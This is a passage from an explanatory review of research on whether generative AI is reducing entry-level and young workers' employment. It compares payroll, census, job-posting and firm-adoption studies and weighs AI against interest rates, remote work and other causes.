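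| Age | More automation use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50+ | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The automation figures are statistically significant only for the two youngest groups, and the complementary figures only for the two oldest, with the over-50s borderline. The automation result for the youngest group persists with newer Claude data, at −8.4%. The evidence on complementary use is weaker. Young workers in occupations with a lot of it did no worse than others, but in the newer data they did not consistently do better.

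The steep decline with age is hard to explain without AI, but the usage data cover only Claude, and the main results use conversations from early 2025, two years after the gap began. A firm that had already stopped hiring juniors for other reasons might well use Claude for more of the work juniors would have done, in which case the lack of juniors would cause the automation.

### Why would AI replace young workers first?

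Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects young workers more because of the kind of knowledge they have. New graduates mostly offer codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, manuals and standard procedures, and language models learn from such texts. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and rarely write down, such as how a particular client reacts to bad news or which part of an old program breaks when someone changes it. AI can't easily learn this knowledge, and may make it more valuable by doing the routine work around it.

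To test the idea, they scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge matters more, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those where tacit knowledge matters more. But the codified score is based largely on how much formal education an occupation requires, and its link with employment is no longer significant once they account for the share of workers with degrees. The result could therefore reflect some other problem in the job market for graduates. The finding on tacit knowledge still holds after the same adjustment.

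In experiments, AI usually helps beginners most. In customer support, for example, novices had the largest productivity gains. Beginners now cost less for what they produce, so one might expect firms to hire more of them, which seems to conflict with the evidence of reduced hiring among young workers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) offers a model that reconciles the two findings. The model ranks a firm's tasks by complexity, with juniors doing the simpler ones and seniors the rest.

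Suppose juniors do a firm's 50 simplest tasks, each taking an hour, and the firm needs as much of each task as before.

| Step | Change in junior hours | Junior hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | 50 |
| AI takes over the ten simplest tasks | −10 | 40 |
| AI raises juniors' output per hour by 20% | −6.7 | 33.3 |
| Juniors take over three tasks from seniors | +2.5 | 35.8 |

The experiments give everyone a fixed task, so they measure only the 20% gain and not the effect of the ten tasks that juniors no longer do. In this example, the firm needs 28% fewer junior hours, and its output would have to grow by about 40% to keep all its juniors busy.

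Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for these steps in job advertisements, using a language model to match 355,013 of them to standard tasks. At firms that adopted AI, tasks exposed to AI became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs but not in those for senior jobs, though the evidence is only borderline significant. They found little sign of juniors taking over senior tasks, the only step that would have created work for juniors.

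### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger combined LinkedIn profiles with almost 200 million job advertisements to see whether firms that adopt generative AI employ fewer junior workers. They searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to identify those for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one such job by March 2025. Only 10,433 of the 281,111 firms qualified, but these are large and account for about 16% of jobs in the data.

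From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also shows a relative decline of about 9%, so a general slump at adopters can't explain the result. The decline came mainly from slower hiring, and juniors at adopters had become less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere.

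The decline started suspiciously early, since few of these firms had advertised for an integrator by the beginning of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Hosseini and Lichtinger also dated each firm's adoption by its first integrator advertisement and found junior employment 8% lower eight quarters later. But their data end in March 2025, so that figure is based only on the small minority of firms that had adopted by early 2023.

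In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found that job advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release, a larger fall than in related technical occupations.

### British firms

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared British firms whose employees had high and low average exposure scores, before and after ChatGPT's release. The highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, and became 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies, according to *Generative AI* (2026), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

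The 4.5% covers all of a firm's staff, so the effect on juniors must be much larger. If juniors made up a third of staff and accounted for the whole loss, their number would have fallen by about 14%.

In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink says the effects are heavily concentrated in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage industries, firms exposed to AI and firms not exposed to it behaved much alike. He also thinks the cuts may reflect uncertainty more than automation, since firms unsure whether they will need people in a few years have a reason to delay hiring.

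### Government records of hiring and graduates

ADP's clients and LinkedIn's users don't represent all employers and workers, so government records are a valuable check. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper from April, Tucker (2026) used records that link employees to employers. The records identify a worker's industry but not occupation, so he compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, hires of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Employment in that age group fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appears in most sectors. However, Tucker also found some evidence that employment trends had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

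By early 2025 the hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered, but that doesn't mean they were hiring as many young people as before. The hiring rate is the number of hires divided by the number of employees. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, the rate is 40%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35 a year, the rate is still about 40%, but five fewer young people are hired each year.

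A second Census paper, *Graduating into Disruption*, which Tucker and two colleagues published in September 2026, follows graduates wherever they end up working. The team calculated each college major's exposure to AI from the occupations its new graduates used to enter, and fixed these scores in advance so that graduates' later choices couldn't affect them. They then ranked the majors by exposure, divided them into tenths and linked graduation records to employment and earnings.

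Graduates from the tenth of majors most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of that fall came from lower pay within the industries that hired them, and the other half from moving to lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail, according to Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*. Studies of occupations miss the graduates who end up in these lower-paying industries, because a computer science graduate who works in a café isn't counted as a young programmer.

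The losses shrink in the years after graduation as some graduates move to better jobs, but they don't disappear within the period studied. Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that earnings in the most exposed majors had already weakened before ChatGPT's release, so at least part of the 13% may come from that earlier decline.

### Where the studies agree and differ

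| Study | Group | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | Same age, less exposed occupations | 19% lower employment |
| Tucker | US workers aged 22–24 in the most exposed industries | Same age, less exposed industries | 12% lower employment |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff at US firms that adopted AI | Junior staff at other firms | 9% lower employment |
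| Klein Teeselink | All staff at exposed UK firms | Staff at less exposed firms | 4.5% lower employment |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | US graduates of the most exposed majors | Graduates of less exposed majors | 5 points less likely to have a job at first |

The studies that follow employers all find that the losses are among young or junior staff and come mainly from reduced hiring. Their estimates differ in size partly because the effect is diluted in studies of exposed industries or adopting firms, which also contain many jobs that AI can't do. The studies also cover different periods, with Tucker's ten quarters ending in 2025 and the ADP gap still widening in 2026.

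The agreement between these studies is slightly weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them rank jobs by similar exposure scores. If the scores mainly pick out graduate office work, anything else that hurt young office workers would affect the results of every study that uses them. Hosseini and Lichtinger avoid this problem in their main comparison, which relies on firms' job adverts.

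The findings on pay are less consistent. Klein Teeselink found that salaries fell in exposed British firms and occupations, and Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in exposed US industries. In the ADP data, young workers' starting salaries aren't clearly related to exposure. The 13% fall for graduates doesn't necessarily contradict this, because ADP's figures for exposed jobs cover only the people who got them, while the graduate study also includes those who had to settle for other work. This difference can't explain the half of the loss that arose within industries, unless graduates took lower-level jobs in those industries. ADP's figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

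The largest doubt about the 19% is how far it applies outside ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the monthly one. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. In the national survey, the difference was about 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

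The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs and ADP shows it growing 7 points slower. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains only part of this difference. The decline in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans.

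The estimated effects are smaller in other countries. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Swedish research that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The Danish researchers, whose data end in 2024, found no effect on employment.

### What happens to training if junior jobs disappear?

Junior jobs are also how most professions train people. Klein Teeselink told Singh that young people usually do tedious work for modest pay and gain expertise by doing it. AI can upset this bargain by making their work less valuable to the firm, even if their pay stays the same. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year, and she reviews documents that would otherwise cost the firm $55,000 to review. The net cost of training her is $5,000 a year. If software can review the same documents for $5,000,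 her work saves the firm only $5,000, and the net cost of training her rises to $55,000.

The firm might still pay this if it could be sure of keeping her, but once she has the experience, a competitor can hire her without having paid for her training. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training. If AI does make tacit knowledge more valuable, firms could end up cutting the jobs in which people acquire it.

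Hiring fewer juniors would reduce the supply of experienced staff slowly. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 juniors a year, 400 of them are still there ten years later, and those 400 then work for another 25 years. The profession would then have 10,000 experienced workers at any time. If firms hire 20% fewer juniors, that number stays the same for a decade. After that, 320 people a year become experienced instead of 400, and the total starts to shrink by 80 a year, or less than 1%. Firms that cut junior hiring in 2023 would not notice a shortage until the 2030s, and replacing the missing staff would take another ten years.

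How much this matters depends on what AI can do by then. If it can also do the experienced workers' tasks, there will be no shortage, but many more jobs will be lost. If it can't, salaries for experienced staff should rise, and firms may go back to training people or find quicker ways to train them, perhaps with AI as a tutor.

Firms may also change their minds much sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that if employers have overestimated how soon AI can automate junior work, the fall in junior employment could be temporary. But students are already reacting to the weak market. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026, so employers that start hiring again in a few years may find fewer graduates.

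## Is AI the cause of the fall in entry-level hiring?

Entry-level hiring began to fall in 2022, when few firms used AI, so AI probably did not start the fall, but it may well have deepened it since 2024. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely office jobs, many of them for graduates. Higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom affected the same jobs at about the same time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to separate their effects from those of AI.

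### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Employers started advertising fewer jobs exposed to AI about seven months before ChatGPT came out. *Looking for the Ladder*, a study of 238 million US job postings by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The economists also doubt that firms could have reorganised so quickly. Among young software developers and customer service staff, almost half of the decline in the payroll data had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for businesses.

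Unemployment insurance records also suggest that the deterioration began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that workers in each of 22 broad occupation groups were claiming benefits. Office workers are normally much less likely to claim than, say, construction workers. That gap began to narrow in early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, claims in the groups most exposed to AI levelled off, whereas they should have risen if AI was causing job losses.

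These records are of little use for studying entry-level hiring, though, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. To study new graduates, Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles instead. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and their shortfall also began before ChatGPT's release. They were under-represented in well-paid jobs too, which suggests a broad slump in good graduate jobs.

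The payroll team largely accepts the point about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare jobs within the same firm and month and find that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. SIEPR notes that models could do very little in 2022, and that AI is a more plausible cause by 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. The decline has also sped up. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024, then by more than 4% a year (Fortune, 2026).

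Firms' expectations that AI would improve can't explain a fall in hiring that began in spring 2022, unless employers foresaw ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as postings for jobs exposed to AI peaked, and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Firms tend to postpone expansion when borrowing costs more. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher rates hit exposed jobs hardest because about 38% of workers in those jobs are employed in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of workers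 in the least exposed jobs. Postings for exposed jobs also fell more than those for less exposed jobs in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

Frank and colleagues tested this with their unemployment records. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when they ignored interest rates, but this extra effect was no longer significant when they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate. However, interest rates and AI use both rose in 2023, and their effects are hard to separate using a single national interest rate.

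The payroll team instead compared occupations, using published estimates of how much employment in each one responds to interest rates. They found that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates, because the most sensitive jobs include ones with little exposure to AI, such as construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity narrows the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

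This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because the estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from rate changes before 2020, don't distinguish young workers from old, and mostly reflect effects on industries that make goods. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that they stopped rising in 2023 and then fell, but the shortfall in young workers' employment kept growing. Interest rates are therefore a poor explanation for why the decline has continued, though they are a good explanation for why it began when it did.

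### Over-hiring, taxes and outsourcing

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen further, relative to other jobs, than it would have if firms were only correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 points from 2018–2019 to a peak in mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back where it started, and it has since dropped by about 17 more points. The peak came so early that the collapse of in-person work probably contributed as much to it as over-hiring in offices did.

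Over-hiring was most obvious in technology, but the payroll study found much the same gap after leaving out technology firms, and again after leaving out computer occupations. *Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, says that technology employment grew sharply in the early 2020s but has fallen by only 0.7% since 2023, which is too little to explain much of the trouble graduates are having.

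A change in US tax law might also have discouraged firms from hiring programmers. From 2022, firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at the 21% corporate rate, though it has no cash left. Frank and colleagues mention the tax change as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. The change can't explain much of the gap, because the gap persists when technology firms are excluded. The gap has also kept growing since Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

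Outsourcing to cheaper countries should mainly affect jobs that people can do remotely. But employment of young workers has also fallen in jobs exposed to AI that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Outsourcing may have contributed to the decline, but it can't fully explain it.

### A general slump in hiring

A hiring freeze shrinks the 22–25 age group even if employers have nothing against young people, because workers soon age out of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that a year without hiring or dismissals would cut the group by 25% in an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age. Older groups would stay the same size, because younger colleagues age into them.

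A general hiring freeze should reduce advertisements for junior and senior jobs equally. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for both fell roughly in parallel in exposed occupations, and Frank and colleagues cite a similar result from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But Westby, Modestino and Cheng found a larger fall for junior software developers. The results may differ because their study looked at one occupation instead of many, or because the studies defined junior jobs differently.

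Young people without degrees are struggling too. Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found that, once they excluded students, young people without degrees had done slightly worse than graduates. This counts against the view that AI is behind most of young people's difficulties, because AI is best at the work graduates do.

However, a slump that affected all young workers equally would open a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs only if exposed jobs depended more on hiring people in their early twenties. Many do, because they hire graduates, who start work at 22 or later, while other workers often start at 18. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the sample for that age group is smaller. The slump probably explains much of the general weakness in youth employment,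 but not why exposed jobs have done worse.

### Remote work

Remote work is the strongest alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, because it gives employers a reason to avoid beginners in particular. Beginners need to be supervised and to learn from colleagues, and both are harder to do remotely. A remote employer can also recruit experienced people from anywhere in the country.

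*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that are easy to do from home are mostly the ones AI can help with (the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77), so the paper estimated each factor's effect on the junior share of new hires, first separately and then together. The table shows the change in that share by 2023–2025, in percentage points, for occupations one standard deviation more exposed.

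| Exposure to | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

The effect of AI shrinks because an estimate that leaves out remote work also picks up part of remote work's effect. With both measures in standard deviations,

AI effect estimated alone = AI's own effect + correlation × remote work's effect

The figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.65 in this regression, so AI's apparent effect is −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42), or about −1.33. On these estimates, remote work accounts for more than two-thirds of that effect.

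Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 with similarly exposed firms that hadn't. The share of hires and postings open to juniors later fell by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had.

The New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment figures, estimating that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment. The unemployment rate for recent graduates rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). In occupations suited to remote work, young graduates' unemployment rose by about one point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while it fell slightly for graduates aged 29 and over, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In other occupations, there was little difference between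 younger and older graduates. A New York Fed researcher cautions in Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) that the explanation for the rise could change over the next few years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the payroll data. Allowing for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, reduces the gap they find only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The difference must come from the data or the definitions. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and classify jobs as junior from titles and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues classify workers by age. A 24-year-old in a job titled "associate" might count as junior in the payroll study but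 not in Lambert and Schindler's.

Remote work doesn't fully fit the timing either. It spread in 2020 and 2021, so it fits a decline that began in 2022 better than AI does, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gap was still growing in 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they don't cover that later growth.

Remote work may also have made it easier for AI to replace junior workers. The Harvard economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work split junior jobs into separate routine tasks and put them in a form that machines can read. If he is right, a regression that controls for remote work may understate AI's effect.

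### More graduates, or a worse market for them?

An oversupply of graduates would raise their unemployment, but it should also lower starting pay and put more of them into graduate jobs, since employers would have more applicants to choose from. The payroll data show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI and no clear link between exposure and starting pay, so supply can't be the main cause. College enrolment rates are also about the same as three years ago, according to EIG. The gap between graduates' unemployment rate and the higher rate among other young people has narrowed, but InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* attributes this to young people without degrees leaving the labour force, which means they no longer count as unemployed.

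Other problems in the graduate job market may explain the fall in hiring. For example, recent graduates might be less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their education. The payroll team's regressions allow for such problems by controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree. The next table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

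| Allowing for | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | 17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Share of postings offering remote work | 15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees | 8.0 | ±11.2 |

Of the three controls, only education changes the estimate much. With all three included, the estimate is not statistically significant, and its range runs from a gap of about 19 points to an advantage of 3 points for the exposed jobs. The data are therefore consistent both with AI having no effect and with it having an effect as large as the original gap.

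Whether 9.1 or 17.9 is the better estimate depends on what the education control removes. Suppose young workers' employment falls by 18% in highly exposed graduate jobs and by 9% in moderately exposed graduate jobs, but stays the same in unexposed jobs, none of which needs a degree. The gap between highly exposed and unexposed jobs is 18 points. Controlling for education means comparing graduate jobs only with each other, which reduces the gap to 9 points. That is the right answer if a bad market for graduates caused the 9% fall in the moderately exposed jobs, because the control has then removed a confounder. But if AI caused that fall too, the control has removed half of AI's effect.

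AI could plausibly harm graduates as a group, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Like the example, the real data contain no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

Two further findings offer limited evidence in opposite directions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. A bad market for graduates can't easily explain that. Frank and colleagues used course syllabuses to measure how much of each graduate's education overlapped with tasks AI can do. If AI had made such knowledge worthless, graduates with more overlap should have done worse after ChatGPT's release, but they found their first jobs slightly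 faster. However, the newest syllabuses date from 2017.

### Why is the gap smaller in national surveys?

For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's data, compared with 2.2 points in the American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error allows for a gap of up to 5.5 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The kind of worker does not explain the difference between the two sources either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues limited the survey to full-time employees, as in their own sample, the gap was 1.9 points. The survey's weights matter somewhat more. The Census Bureau weights respondents so that the sample matches the population, and in 2024 it changed these weights after revising its estimates of immigration. Without the weights, the gap is 4.7 points, so they may account for 2.5 points of the 11-point difference.

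Some of the rest could come from young people moving to employers outside the sample. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the payroll study includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. If a bank hires ten fewer analysts and start-ups hire ten more, the payroll sample can show a loss of ten jobs when the country has lost none. New business applications have been well above their pre-pandemic level, so this is possible, but nobody has measured how many young people have made such a move.

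The monthly household survey can't settle the question. Chandar found no clear effect in it before working on the payroll study, and explains in Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the ADP data are more precise. The American Community Survey is large enough to be informative, but the comparison ends in 2024, when the payroll study's within-firm estimates start to show a decline, so it misses the period when AI is most likely to have had an effect.

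### What counts in favour of AI?

The gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, because models have improved and more firms use them. Events in 2020 to 2022 could explain the continued growth only if they affected hiring after a long delay.

In occupations exposed to AI, employment has held up well for experienced workers but not for beginners. This rules out a simple fall in demand for what those occupations produce. But remote work and a hiring freeze would also hurt beginners most, so the age pattern doesn't make AI a more likely cause than either of them.

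The link between young workers' job losses and the use of AI to automate work points more specifically to AI, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce it. However, a shortage of junior workers could also lead firms to automate more.

The payroll team also found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states where use is lowest. This too is consistent with AI causing the fall, but states that use a lot of AI probably also have many technology firms and remote workers, which could explain the difference.

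Economists who know this evidence well still disagree. As Gaines reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Brynjolfsson thinks AI is partly responsible, while Deming thinks remote work is the more likely cause. Anders Humlum, who co-wrote the Danish study, points out that the firms spending most on AI are hiring more people. The most reasonable reading is that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline, remote work made it worse for beginners, and AI has probably added to it since about 2024, though nobody can yet say by how much.

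### What data would separate the causes?

Occupation scores can't settle the dispute, because AI and remote work affect similar occupations. Lambert and Schindler call for records of which firms actually use AI, as do Frank and colleagues. ADP's records can't provide this because the firms are anonymous, so researchers can't match them to outside information on AI use. The payroll team would also like frequent records of all workers, including their ages and occupations, to show whether young people missing from large firms have found jobs at small ones.

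Even with complete records, it would be hard to isolate AI's effect on hiring because firms choose when to adopt it. A growing firm may buy AI while hiring more juniors, and a struggling one may buy it to stop hiring. The clearest test would compare firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their business. For example, an accounting software company could switch on an AI agent for a random half of its customers, and for the other half a year later. If the first group hired fewer junior accountants than the second during that year, neither interest rates nor remote work could explain the difference.

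## What happens to jobs in firms that adopt AI?

Most firms that have adopted AI show no clear change in how many people they employ, and the minority that spend heavily on it have grown. Studies of adopters distinguish firms that use AI from those that don't, whereas exposure scores rate two accountancy firms the same even if one uses AI every day and the other bans it. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that grew might have grown anyway, and adopters' staff numbers don't show what happened to jobs at their competitors.

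### Danish workers and their employers

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and got about 25,000 complete replies each time. They linked these replies to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

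Users whose employers encouraged chatbots already earned about 9% more than non-users before ChatGPT was released. Since then, users' earnings and hours have changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, or $1,200 a year on a $60,000 salary. The result is the same for daily users and for those who say chatbots save them more than an hour a day. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out average effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025).

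Humlum and Vestergaard also found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff at much the same rate as other workplaces, including staff early in their careers. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but the workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the fall. This is direct evidence against the idea that adopting AI caused the decline in entry-level jobs, at least in Denmark up to 2024.

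However, the two groups of workplaces didn't differ much in their use of AI. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Encouragement alone raised daily use to 18%. If daily users get 10% more done, an extra 11% of staff using chatbots daily would reduce the number of people an employer needs by only about 1%, which is too small for the study to detect.

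About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. New tasks can protect jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, but not all of them add much to output. Many teachers, for example, now spend time detecting homework written by AI.

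The 2026 version also reports that chatbot users have become more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots especially useful.

### Growth among heavy spenders on AI

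The best-known evidence that adopters grow comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). Kharazian and colleagues matched Ramp's records of business spending to employment data from online professional profiles for 21,559 US firms, up to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then split adopters into the top third by initial AI spending per employee and the rest, and compared each group with firms of the same kind that adopted later.

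| | Top third by AI spending per employee | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average staff before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Change in employment | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| Change in entry-level employment | +12.0% | −1.7% |

Neither change among the other adopters is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 10.2% gain is an average over the two years after adoption. The estimated gain is 21% after one year and 57% after two, but the later figures are imprecise because fewer firms adopted early enough to be tracked that long.

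AI probably did not cause gains this large. A firm with 27 staff that spends $33.67 a month per employee pays about $900 a month for AI, less than a tenth of one employee's average salary in this group. A 57% gain would mean hiring about 15 extra people. More likely, firms that are about to expand, perhaps because they have just raised money, buy AI and hire people at the same time. Comparing them with later adopters accounts for lasting differences between firms but not for this timing. Kharazian and colleagues found that in 3 of the 11 months they checked before adoption, employment at the heavy spenders already differed measurably from that of the comparison firms.

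The heavy spenders also had far fewer staff before adoption, about 44,000 compared with about 770,000 at the other adopters, based on the averages in the table. A 10.2% gain at the heavy spenders would be about 4,500 jobs. The estimate for the other adopters has a 95% range from a loss of 3.7% to a gain of 2.5%, and a 3.7% loss would be about 28,000 jobs. Adopters as a whole could therefore have lost jobs, although Kharazian and colleagues say their results counter predictions of broad job loss.

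The gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. Employment at heavy spenders in that sector rose by 13.4%. At the other adopters, which are mostly larger, the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point. This is at least in the same direction as the fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at large US adopters.

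Staff numbers also leave out freelancers, who may be easier to replace because a firm can just stop commissioning them. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which also uses Ramp's records, finds that firms that had relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces cut that spending after ChatGPT's release and adopted AI more intensively than other firms. Each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with about three cents more spent on AI, as Kharazian and colleagues report. If AI replaced that work, it was far cheaper, but firms may also have dropped some of the work.

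Other studies of adopters find little change in employment. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) examined more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average and left employment unchanged in the short run. A Federal Reserve note by Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber found no evidence that adopters advertised fewer jobs, according to SIEPR. But job advertisements may be becoming a less reliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they are less serious about filling.

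### What employers report and expect

In US Census data, only 5% of firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses, according to SIEPR. These answers may miss some avoided hiring, because a manager who doesn't replace someone who leaves might not think of that as a job lost to AI.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same Census survey, found that 66% of the firms using AI use it to help workers with their tasks, while 2% report cutting jobs. But firms that had built AI into functions such as marketing or accounting, or had invested in it for their operations, were more likely to have shrinking employment. After the study controlled for these deeper changes, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not linked to shrinking employment. Jobs may disappear when a firm reorganises its work around AI rather than when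 employees start using a chatbot. Firms already trying to cut costs may also be keener to reorganise.

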